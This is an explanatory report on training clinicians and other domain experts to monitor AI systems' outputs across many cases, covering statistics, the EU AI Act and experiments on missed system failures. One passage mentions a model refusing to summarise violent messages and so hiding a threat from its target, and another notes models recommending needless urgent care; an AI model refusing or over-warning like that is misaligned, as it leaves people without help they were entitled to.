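# Training domain experts to oversee the aggregate behavior of AI systems

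## What it means to oversee a pattern of outputs

Hospitals, courts, benefit agencies and online platforms use AI systems to draft, score or sort large numbers of cases. The familiar safeguard is a professional who checks cases one at a time, such as a doctor reading a draft letter, a judge looking at a risk score, or a moderator confirming that a post should come down. Aggregate oversight means judging whether a system's outputs, taken together over many cases, match what the organisation intended, and acting on the system when they do not. In this report, the overseer is the person who monitors the system and intervenes, usually an expert in the field the system serves rather than an engineer.

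A hypothetical hospital uses a language model to draft 10,000 replies a month to patients' messages, and a nurse or physician reads each draft before sending it. About 2% of the replies, or about 200 a month, are missed-urgency replies, which fail to urge same-day care when they should. A few are obvious mistakes, but most are harder to spot. For example, a patient writes that a surgical wound looks redder than yesterday, with no fever, and the draft advises an appointment "within a few days". A clinician could defend that advice. But the hospital never meant to give it to every borderline patient, or to give it more often to patients who write in Spanish than to those who write in English. A clinician can't see either pattern by reading one draft.

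### Faults that show only in aggregate

A system that sorts messages into urgent and routine applies a threshold between them. If that threshold is shifted slightly too far towards routine, every reply near it shifts in the same direction. A clinician reviewing one of these drafts sees a judgement call. Detecting the shifted threshold requires counting how the system made many such calls and comparing the results with how the hospital's own clinicians would have made them.

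Detecting unequal treatment of groups requires comparing many cases. Suppose 30% of English messages about chest discomfort get same-day advice and 18% of Spanish ones do. Each reply may still look reasonable, and part of the gap may come from differences in what the two groups write about. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades from each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds were disproportionately affected. A student could not have seen this pattern from their own grade. The case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

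Inconsistency between like cases is a related fault. For example, two patients describe the same symptoms in different words, and one is advised to be seen the same day while the other is told "within a few days". Either answer might pass review on its own, but the hospital cannot have both as its policy. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how well it handles them. A tool that did well in September may do worse in January because the vendor updated the model or a winter virus changed what patients write about. The clinician reading January's drafts does not have September's to compare them with.

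Rare severe errors are slightly different, because anyone who sees one will recognise it, but an individual reviewer seldom sees one. If one draft in 5,000 recommends a dangerous dose, the hospital's system produces two such drafts a month, and a clinician who reads 300 drafts a month will see one roughly every seventeen months. That clinician will correct it and reasonably assume it was a one-off.

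### In, on and over the loop

Single-decision review means checking one output at a time and accepting, correcting or overriding it. Writers on automation often describe the human role by its position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in a case and produces an output. A person *in* the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, as the hospital's nurses do. A person *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. A person *over* the loop sets the terms on which the system runs, examines its results across many cases, and changes or withdraws it. Some authors use "on" for both of the last two roles. A person doing aggregate oversight is over the loop. The same physician may approve drafts on Monday and, on Friday, study the month's figures to judge whether the hospital wants ten thousand replies to come out this way.

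*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of work in one framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system, and measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a reviewer who dutifully reads every draft but prevents no harm is not overseeing effectively.

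The framework separates the task (people and an AI system doing a job) from the oversight of the task, and divides the oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, overseers halt, change or override single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they look across many cases, often over days or weeks, and their findings lead to changes in the system, the task or the organisation. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts. Overseers in each layer follow the same cycle. They monitor, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did.

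| Layer | Monitor | Assess risk | Decide | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A nurse reads a draft | Could waiting harm this patient? | Send, edit or discard | Rewrites the advice and flags the draft to the overseer |
| Systemic | A physician overseer reads a sample and compares rates | Are missed-urgency replies too common, and among whom? | Keep, restrict or change the tool | Limits the tool to routine messages, or has the vendor correct it |
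| Compliance | A compliance officer reads complaints and the overseer's findings | Does the pattern breach the law or the vendor's contract? | Whether to compel a correction | Orders retraining or suspends use |

These are roles, so one person may hold several. The paper's example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong reading, a clinical safety officer watches dashboards for trends, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports to the vendor.

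Gaube and colleagues also list the conditions for the cycle to work. Overseers must have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it, and interpret them correctly. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. Ofqual's external advisory group lacked the authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

For training domain experts, the framework's weakness is that it mostly describes the systemic layer as the work of developers and system designers, who watch for drift and retrain the model. Whether "within a few days" is too relaxed for a reddening wound is a clinical question that a developer cannot settle from system logs. The radiology illustration does include a senior radiologist who audits decisions, which seems closer to what the job needs. The framework is also a proposal whose effects have not been tested. The paper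 fills in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and the hiring example exposed a danger that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. That is useful, but it does not show that organisations using the template catch more faults.

### The statistical vocabulary

A *rate* is a count divided by the number of cases considered, and the choice of divisor matters. The hospital's 200 missed-urgency replies are 2% of all replies. Suppose 1,000 of the month's messages, or 10%, really call for same-day care. That 10% is the *base rate* of urgency, or how common it is among all cases. The system misses one in five of those 1,000 urgent messages. The 2% and one-in-five figures are both correct, but a committee that hears only the 2% will probably worry less than it should.

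A reply that misses an urgent case is a *false negative*, because the system failed to report something that was there. Urging same-day care for a trivial rash is a *false positive*, or false alarm. The harm each error does differs by field. The EDPS contrasts a bank that annoys a customer by flagging a legitimate payment as fraud with a clinic that fails to detect a breast cancer. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

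How far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate of failures. If a checker catches 90% of the missed-urgency replies and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, then out of 10,000 replies it flags 180 real failures and 490 sound replies. Nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the checker is decent, because sound replies outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1.

No overseer will reread 10,000 replies, so they read a *sample*, ideally a random one, to represent the whole. Samples differ by luck, which is called *chance variation*. If the true rate of missed-urgency replies is 2%, a random sample of 200 contains four on average, but about 96% of such samples contain between one and eight. The measured rate can therefore vary from 0.5% to 4% even when the system hasn't changed. In oversight, a *deviation* is a difference from the intended pattern that is too large to be explained by chance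 variation.

A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the true rate. An overseer who finds four failures in 200 replies can report a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Reading more replies narrows the interval. But it accounts only for chance. It is reliable only if the sample is random and the reader recognises every missed-urgency reply, and it doesn't show when either condition fails.

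For that reason, the overseer's judgement needs measuring too. *Calibration* is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If a physician labels 100 replies as failures, says she is 90% sure of each, and is right about 70, she is overconfident, and any rate calculated from her labels will include her mistakes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, puts some of this into law. As of December 2026, most of the relevant duties do not yet apply because of an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

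Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It binds providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them, whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Until July they had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended text they must "take measures to support the development" of that literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A hospital could plausibly comply by giving staff a short course that doesn't cover rates or sampling.

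Articles 14 and 26 go further but cover only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output), interpret outputs correctly, override or disregard them, and stop the system. Overriding an output involves reviewing a single decision, while monitoring for unexpected performance is hard without looking across cases. However, the article sets no rate, sample or reporting interval for that monitoring.

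Deployers carry the matching duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has them assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and, where a risk appears, inform the relevant parties and suspend use, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises the article. The omnibus left the wording of both articles alone and moved their dates:

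- From 2 December 2027 they apply to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk.
- From 2 August 2028 they apply to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.
- Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

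It is not clear whether the invented hospital's tool would count as high-risk. The plain-language list on the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes safety components of products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, and some tools that control access to essential services. A program that drafts messages does not clearly fit either category, and its classification would depend largely on the purpose its provider states. Official technical standards will not settle the details soon. European Parliament Research reported that, as of October 2026, the only published standard for high-risk systems concerned providers' quality management.

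The new Article 4a, also in the European Parliament and Council text, bears on group comparisons. It lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and other data would not be enough. Deployers who do so must follow strict safeguards, but the article does not require them to look for these biases.

### Individual harm

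Aggregate oversight comes too late to prevent some harm. An overseer who studies March's replies in April may spare patients in May, but cannot help the patient who waited four days in March. The EDPS raises this problem with sampling, where reviewers look at decisions after they have taken effect. Harm may already have happened, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer an error that nobody notices, with no immediate route to redress. The danger grows if the system does worse for a particular group. The EDPS considers the moment before an output takes effect the most consequential one for human oversight, and wants people to receive explanations good enough to let them challenge a decision. Tolerating an error rate is also a moral choice, because a hospital that tolerates a missed-urgency rate of 1% accepts 100 replies a month that miss an urgent case, without the consent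 of the patients who receive them.

All of this is correct, and it shows that aggregate oversight cannot replace a person's right to have their own case reviewed. But individual review corrects one decision at a time, so aggregate oversight is still needed to find the errors that no one contests. A patient told to come in "within a few days" has no way of knowing that others with the same symptoms got same-day advice, so has no reason to complain. The clinician who approved the draft is not much better placed, and experiments suggest that experts working case by case often fail to notice that a system is failing. Once aggregate oversight has found a pattern, the hospital can search its past replies for the same fault and call those patients back. The EDPS itself accepts sampling where volumes are high, provided that samples represent different groups, scrutiny rises with risk, and findings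 lead to changes in the system.

The objection still applies to an organisation that cuts individual review because the monthly rate looks good, or that answers a complaint by citing the rate. A missed-urgency rate of 1% does not show whether a particular patient's reply was one of the misses.

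## What experts notice and miss when they see cases one at a time

In three experiments, published in two papers in 2026, people with medical training worked with an AI system that was wrong in a consistent way, and most of them did not realize that anything was wrong with it. A nurse who approves several hundred drafts a month has read more of the model's output than almost anyone else in the hospital, and the experiments tested assumptions close to the natural one that she would notice if the drafts got worse.

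### A diagnostic system that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The sample was fairly junior, with 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they had edited its advice by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

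Half the participants saw the machine's advice before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the sound without help, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. This second procedure, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think before the advice can anchor them.

Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored higher by accepting every AI recommendation. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people answering without it. The unaided baseline is the accuracy of the cognitive-forcing group's first answers, given before seeing the AI's advice, which stayed about the same throughout. Some participants must therefore have given up correct answers after seeing bad advice.

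Forming a judgement before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, the cognitive-forcing group got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Each group had 24 people, and the researchers had predicted the opposite result, so this is better read as a failure to find a benefit than as proof that the technique does harm.

After the experiment, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants' 58% accuracy there means they rejected 58% of the recommendations. Most of them still did not report a decline, even when asked. Apparently, people can correct many individual outputs without concluding that the system has become less reliable.

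Part of the reason may be that participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could see only whether the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of recordings correctly and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with a system that is 90% accurate on about 26% of recordings, and with one that is 60% accurate on about 44%. In a block of ten recordings, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, and each time she would have to work out whether she or the AI was wrong.

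Many participants seem to have doubted themselves. Their confidence in their own classifications fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, but trust had not until the fourth. In the cognitive-forcing group, confidence fell even in the answers people gave before they saw the advice, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement rather than the AI. Similarly, a nurse who notices that she is rewriting more drafts than last month could decide that she has become fussy or that her patients have become more complicated.

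### How acting on a label changes the evidence

Feedback on outcomes should make a faulty system easier to catch. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors such feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited doctors through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed answers from 105 in their first experiment. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor chose whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

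Patients with either label had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it. Even so, the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. The doctors' average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

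In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The doctors gave the drug to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

The average treatment rates and the programmed recovery rates show roughly what a typical doctor in each experiment would have seen:

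| | Useful drug, "high" label | Useful drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug, of 30 | 27 | 17 | 23 | 11 |
| Treated patients who recovered | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Patients not given the drug | 3 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Untreated patients who recovered | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
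| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the drug was effective, about 65% of the "high" patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low" ones. The AI's labels appeared accurate only because the doctors had withheld a good drug more often from patients labeled "low". Comparing only the treated patients would have revealed this, since they recovered at the same rate in both groups.

With the useless drug, patients in both groups recovered equally often overall, so the doctors could not have gone wrong in that way. But they saw about twice as many "high" patients as "low" patients take the drug and get better, 16 against 8. Anyone who judges a drug by how often treatment and recovery occur together will think it works better for the "high" group. To find out that the drug did nothing, the doctors had to look at untreated patients, and each had left only about seven "high" patients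 untreated. Psychologists call the resulting belief a causal illusion. Doctors who gave more doses to "low" patients also rated the drug higher for them (a correlation of 0.57), which fits this explanation, although Vinas and colleagues note that they cannot prove from their design that the dosing caused the ratings.

The two sets of ratings are very similar, even though one drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points and the other didn't raise it at all. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered. The doctors seem to have based their ratings on roughly that figure, lowered them because of the "low" label, and made little use of the untreated patients. If so, the almost perfect rating of 51 in the first experiment was a coincidence.

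Vinas and colleagues raise the objection that it may have been reasonable to follow the labels. The disease and the drug were unfamiliar, nobody had told the doctors that the AI was experimental, and medical training teaches people to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason to depart from it. This may excuse the treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for the ratings, because the doctors had seen whether 60 patients recovered. In the first experiment, the labels' influence on treatment did not detectably depend on how reliable doctors thought the AI was or how they felt about AI in general.

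The nurse in the invented hospital faces a similar problem. When a draft advises an appointment "within a few days" and she sends it, nobody examines the patient that day. If the wound heals, the advice looks sound, but if the patient goes to an emergency department across town, she may never hear of it. The advice partly determines which outcomes she sees, and more months of the same experience will not correct for that.

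### Pay gaps seen in pairs and in tables

None of these three experiments gave participants a running summary of the cases. Older research on sex discrimination in pay compared what people notice with and without one. *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination* (Major, Quinton and McCoy, 2002) explains why the format should matter. One person's pay can differ from another's for many legitimate reasons, so a single comparison seldom shows whether there was discrimination. Those reasons become implausible only when the same difference recurs across many people.

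Faye Crosby and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brain’s Use of Shortcuts Can Be a Route to Bias* (1995), they wrote job descriptions for men and women at an imaginary company, set the women's salaries at 80% of comparable men's, and asked male Yale undergraduates to look for unfairness. Students who compared one man with one woman at a time saw none, while those who saw all the salaries together spotted the pattern easily. Crosby attributed the failure to ordinary cognition, much like an optical illusion, rather than to sexism. The students were not pay specialists, but they knew what they were looking for and the gap was large.

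Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes several later experiments that used a company with ten departments. Half of the students received everyone's sex, performance and salary in one large table, and the other half saw the departments one at a time. The students with the large table were much more likely to detect discrimination.

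Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, found a subtler result, summarised by Opotow (1992) in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*. People who saw the data in either format could recognise that women earned less, but only those who saw it in aggregate attributed the gap to discrimination. This doesn't quite match Crosby's finding that students missed the unfairness altogether, but it may be closer to what happens on a hospital ward. A nurse could well notice that several Spanish-speaking patients got later appointments this week, and find a sensible reason for each one.

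Some kinds of unfairness are hard to see even in a table. Rutte and colleagues (1994), in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, varied how the unfairness showed up within departments. People easily detected it when the better-qualified sex earned less, but found it harder to detect when that sex earned more, though not by enough. Suppose Spanish-speaking patients tend to write only when they are quite ill, and 32% of their messages get same-day advice, against 30% of English ones. The figures look fair, but a fair rate for the Spanish messages might be 45%. A physician overseer would have to know how urgent the two sets of messages were to interpret the two rates.

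The participants in that experiment also judged the same kind of discrimination more unfair when it disadvantaged women than when it disadvantaged men. In two further experiments in *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, Rutte and Messick (1996) found that fairness judgements changed with the amount and format of the information, and that men and women judged differently.

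Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, examined the reasons for such differences. Participants learned a rule that used three performance scores to determine who deserved a pay rise, then screened a panel's decisions one at a time and flagged any that might be biased. The researchers analysed the flags with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why one person flags more cases than another. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the person can tell faulty cases from sound ones. *Response bias* is how much evidence the person requires before flagging a case.

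Expectations about who usually suffers discrimination changed people's response bias, and so did harm. People flagged decisions more readily when the panel had denied a rise than when it had granted one, mostly because they set a lower bar for flagging. Harm had only a small effect on their ability to tell just decisions from unjust ones.

Response bias can differ enough between reviewers to make a count of flags misleading. In the theory's simplest form, the evidence of a fault follows one bell curve for sound cases and another for faulty ones, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Suppose two nurses, each with a d′ of 1.5, review the same 300 drafts, six of which are missed-urgency replies. One nurse flags a draft when the evidence is one standard deviation above the average for sound drafts, and the other waits for two. On average, the first nurse raises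 about 51 flags, four of them correct, and the second raises about nine, two of them correct. If the nurses worked on different wards and reviewed similar sets of drafts, an overseer who judged the system by the number of flags would think it had treated the first ward's patients far worse than the second's.

### One patient or a hundred like her

Experts may also give a different answer for a single case than for a group of similar cases. Redelmeier and Tversky (1990), in *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups*, gave practising physicians clinical problems in two versions, one about a single patient and the other about a group of comparable patients. In one problem, a young woman with a fever telephones her doctor, who suspects a virus. She calls again a day or two later, feeling no better and no worse. Physicians were more inclined to bring her in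 for an examination when deciding for her alone than when deciding for a group of women like her. They were also more willing to order a cheap extra test for an individual than for a group.

The hospital's drafts involve almost exactly this decision. A physician who reads one borderline message may want the patient seen today. The same physician, asked what should happen to the hundred such patients who write each month, may accept a few days' wait for most of them, because she is now considering the clinic's capacity and the low rate of serious illness. Neither answer is plainly a mistake, but someone has to choose the standard before anyone counts failures. If she marks individual drafts by the first standard and the hospital sets its policy by the second, she will find a high failure rate in a system that is doing what the hospital intended.

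### Small samples and rare faults

Even with a settled standard, people expect a handful of cases to resemble the whole more closely than it usually does. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked 84 people at professional meetings of psychologists, most of whom would have used statistics in their own research, to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result. They then asked how likely a further group of ten was to give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is about 48%, because results from a group half the size are much noisier.

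In the hospital, a nurse with this belief would feel confident after a week without failures. At a missed-urgency rate of 2%, a nurse who reads 50 drafts has a 36% chance of encountering no failures. If the rate doubled to 4%, about one nurse in eight would still encounter none in her next 50. She could truthfully report no problems in the same week that some of her colleagues each reported three.

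That arithmetic holds only if readers recognise every failure they see, and they are more likely to miss failures when failures are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group suggests that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting one.

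Specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. In a test session where half of the cases were cancers, radiologists missed about 12% of the same cancers.

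These are searches of images, and a nurse reading a 90-word draft is doing a different task, so the percentages may not carry over. If the tendency does, each improvement to the system would make its remaining faults rarer, and the people who check its output would get worse at finding them. A reader who misses 30% of the failures would also report the hospital's 2% failure rate as 1.4%, while feeling just as careful as before.

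### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody sees every kind of case, so overseers also have to use the messages they have read to infer how a system will handle the ones they haven't. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the *human generalization function*. To measure it, they asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They gathered 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

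For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. When their estimates did change, they followed regular patterns. A failure on an easy question lowered people's expectations for a hard one, but a success on an easy question did little to raise them. Such inferences work well for human colleagues, since a doctor who can manage a complicated drug interaction can usually also recognise an infected wound. Language models' abilities are less orderly. One model in the study correctly tracked which positions players held after swaps in a football team, then failed on an almost identical problem.

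A better model can therefore do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. After testing the first model, a user gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no errors. A user who tests the second sees it solve hard problems, trusts it with all of mathematics, and gets wrong answers to single-variable questions. The second model makes more errors in use even though it is at least as good on every question.

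The researchers then scored eight language models by how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' real performance. The score for each question was yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight given to the model's errors. A larger α represents a more cautious user. When α is 1, the user relies on the model if she is more than 50% sure it is right, and when α is 99, only if she is at least 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored worst, with 0.379, because people had become too sure it would be right, while the much weaker Alpaca scored best, with 0.392.

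The gap at the cautious end is small, and the beliefs in this last step came from a statistical model of the survey answers. The language models are also several generations old now, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern in how people inferred what the models could do will probably hold for longer, because it describes people. A nurse who has watched the drafting model resolve a difficult medication question has some reason to think well of it, but little reason to conclude that it can tell which red wounds need attention today.

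### What people judge well

People can judge some aggregates reasonably well. *Man as an Intuitive Statistician* (Peterson and Beach, 1967) reviewed experiments in which people estimated statistics from samples they were shown. Their estimates of proportions and averages were usually close. They estimated the spread of values less accurately, and when new data arrived they revised their beliefs in the right direction but too little.

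Vision scientists have since found that some of this happens at a glance, an ability they call *ensemble perception*. In *Seeing Sets*, Ariely (2001) briefly showed people groups of circles of different sizes. Viewers judged the average size accurately but were very poor at telling whether a particular circle had been in the group. Haberman and Whitney (2007) found that people can similarly judge the average emotion of a group of faces.

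These abilities are consistent with the failures. People appear to summarise what they have seen quite well, but to correct poorly for how they came to see it and for what they did not see. The doctors with the useless drug may have had a fair impression that about 70% of the patients they treated got better, but they failed to compare them with untreated patients. Crosby's students succeeded once they could see all the salaries together, which is the condition under which ensemble perception works.

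A month of drafts does not meet that condition. The nurse reads them in sequence, with other work in between. Unlike a circle's size, a missed urgent case isn't visible at a glance, so someone has to read and judge each draft before there is anything to average. The hospital does need clinicians for that step, and the heart-sound experiment gives modest grounds for relying on them, since participants in the last block used what they heard to reject most of the wrong advice.

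### How far the experiments carry

In the heart-sound experiment, the system went from good to useless within 40 cases, always in the same order and never recovering. A hospital's system is more likely to lose a few percentage points of accuracy over several months, or to fail for one group of patients and work for the rest. Real overseers might do worse than the participants because these failures are harder to notice, and Schlicker and colleagues add that fatigue, competing demands and time pressure would make the task harder still. But a clinician who uses a tool for a year has much longer to learn how it behaves than a participant has in one session, and she can consult vital signs, the patient's history and a colleague. The experiment's last block also combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which fault produced the results there.

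The drug experiments gave the doctors, whose profession was self-reported, even less information. They had only a label, two possible actions and an outcome, with no patient history and no information about how the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think physicians with research training might have probed the labels more actively, for example by withholding the drug from some "high" patients to see what happened, but they did not compare specialties.

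Perhaps the most important limit of these experiments for aggregate oversight is that nobody had trained the participants for it. Their task was to classify sounds or treat patients, and the researchers did not ask them to keep a tally, look for a trend or report a suspicion. The experiments therefore show what capable people do when an organisation gives them cases to handle and assumes they will also watch the system. Separate evidence addresses whether training corrects these errors.

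The doctors in the AI experiments never received a summary, and the people who received summaries in the pay experiments were mostly students judging an imaginary company. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to track how often conditions occur and how the system performs for different groups of patients, with clinicians supplying the medical judgement. This is a sensible inference from both sets of experiments, but none of them tested whether a clinician given such a summary would have caught the failing system.

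## Writing down the intended behavior so that a pattern can be checked

If a monthly summary shows that 18% of Spanish messages about chest discomfort get same-day advice, a clinician can't judge that figure until the hospital has decided what it should be. The hospital told its drafting model to "urge same-day care when there are warning signs", but didn't specify what the signs are or how many failures are too many. An intent statement fills those gaps with a written, checkable description of how the system should behave across many cases, including rates and tolerances.

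### From cases to rules

Starting with real cases helps because they raise questions that people don't think of in a meeting. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool with three layers for people who write rules for language models. A case is one input together with the model's output. A concept is a named and defined group of cases, such as "medical advice". A policy rule is an if-then statement about concepts. For example, if a text contains medical advice and an endorsement, the model should leave out the endorsement.

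In the hospital, two physicians and a triage nurse might collect 150 past messages with their drafts, including known failures and borderline cases such as the reddening wound. They sort these into concepts and define each one precisely enough for a colleague to apply it. "Possible wound infection" might mean a surgical wound less than 30 days old with spreading redness, pus or fever (the clinical details are invented). To write that definition, they have to decide whether redness alone is enough, and suppose they decide it is. The draft should then urge same-day care whenever a message fits "possible wound infection". They should make that decision with all the patients who send such messages in mind, since Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians choose differently for one patient than for a group.

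Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 12 people who worked on AI safety policy at Apple. In hour-long sessions, they looked at 400 emails and text messages that testers had written to cause trouble, along with a language model's summaries of them. The participants wrote 24 rules and defined 31 new concepts. Some rules were exceptions to broader bans. For example, one participant realised that a model that refuses to summarise violent messages would hide a threat from the person being threatened, and wrote a rule to show such messages with a warning. All 12 found it easier to spot gaps in a policy with the tool than in their normal work. However, they all worked for one company, and the study did not compare their rules with rules written in the usual way.

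Counting the cases under a concept requires deciding which cases belong there. Lam and colleagues used a language model to do this and compared its labels with one author's for 300 cases, 30 for each of ten concepts. The labels matched in 85.8% of the cases. The model found 99.2% of the cases that the author put under a concept (its *recall*), but only 67.2% of the cases it picked belonged there (its *precision*). This balance is sensible for finding examples but is a problem for measuring a rate, because about a third of the messages counted as urgent would not be urgent, and the hospital would have to correct for the model's errors.

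The recall figure is also less certain than it looks. The 300 cases included nearly all of those the model had picked, but only about 175 of the nearly 3,900 it had passed over. The reported average is what one missed case among those 175 would produce. If the model missed cases at the same rate across everything it passed over, it missed about 22 in all and recall was nearer 80%, although an estimate from one case is very rough.

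### Rates and tolerances

A rule about single drafts becomes a statement about a pattern once it has a divisor, an intended rate and a tolerance, which is the worst true rate the hospital will accept before it acts. In the invented hospital, 1,000 of the month's 10,000 messages call for same-day care, and its intent statement might contain four lines:

| Statement | Divisor | Intended rate | Tolerance |
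|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgency: the message fits a warning-sign concept, but the draft does not urge same-day care | 1,000 urgent messages | 5% (50 a month) | 10% (100 a month) |
| Needless urgency: the message fits no warning-sign concept, but the draft urges same-day care | 9,000 other messages | 5% (450 a month) | 8% (720 a month) |
| Equal treatment: the gap in missed urgency between Spanish and English messages | Urgent messages in each language | No gap | 5 percentage points |
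| Consistency: the advice changes when the same facts come in a different tone or language | Pairs of test messages | 2% | 5% |

The system currently misses 200 of the 1,000 urgent messages, or 20%, which is twice the tolerance.

Without the line on needless urgency, a model could pass by telling all 10,000 patients to come in today. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on written cases, and most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Those models are old by now, so the size of the tendency may have changed.

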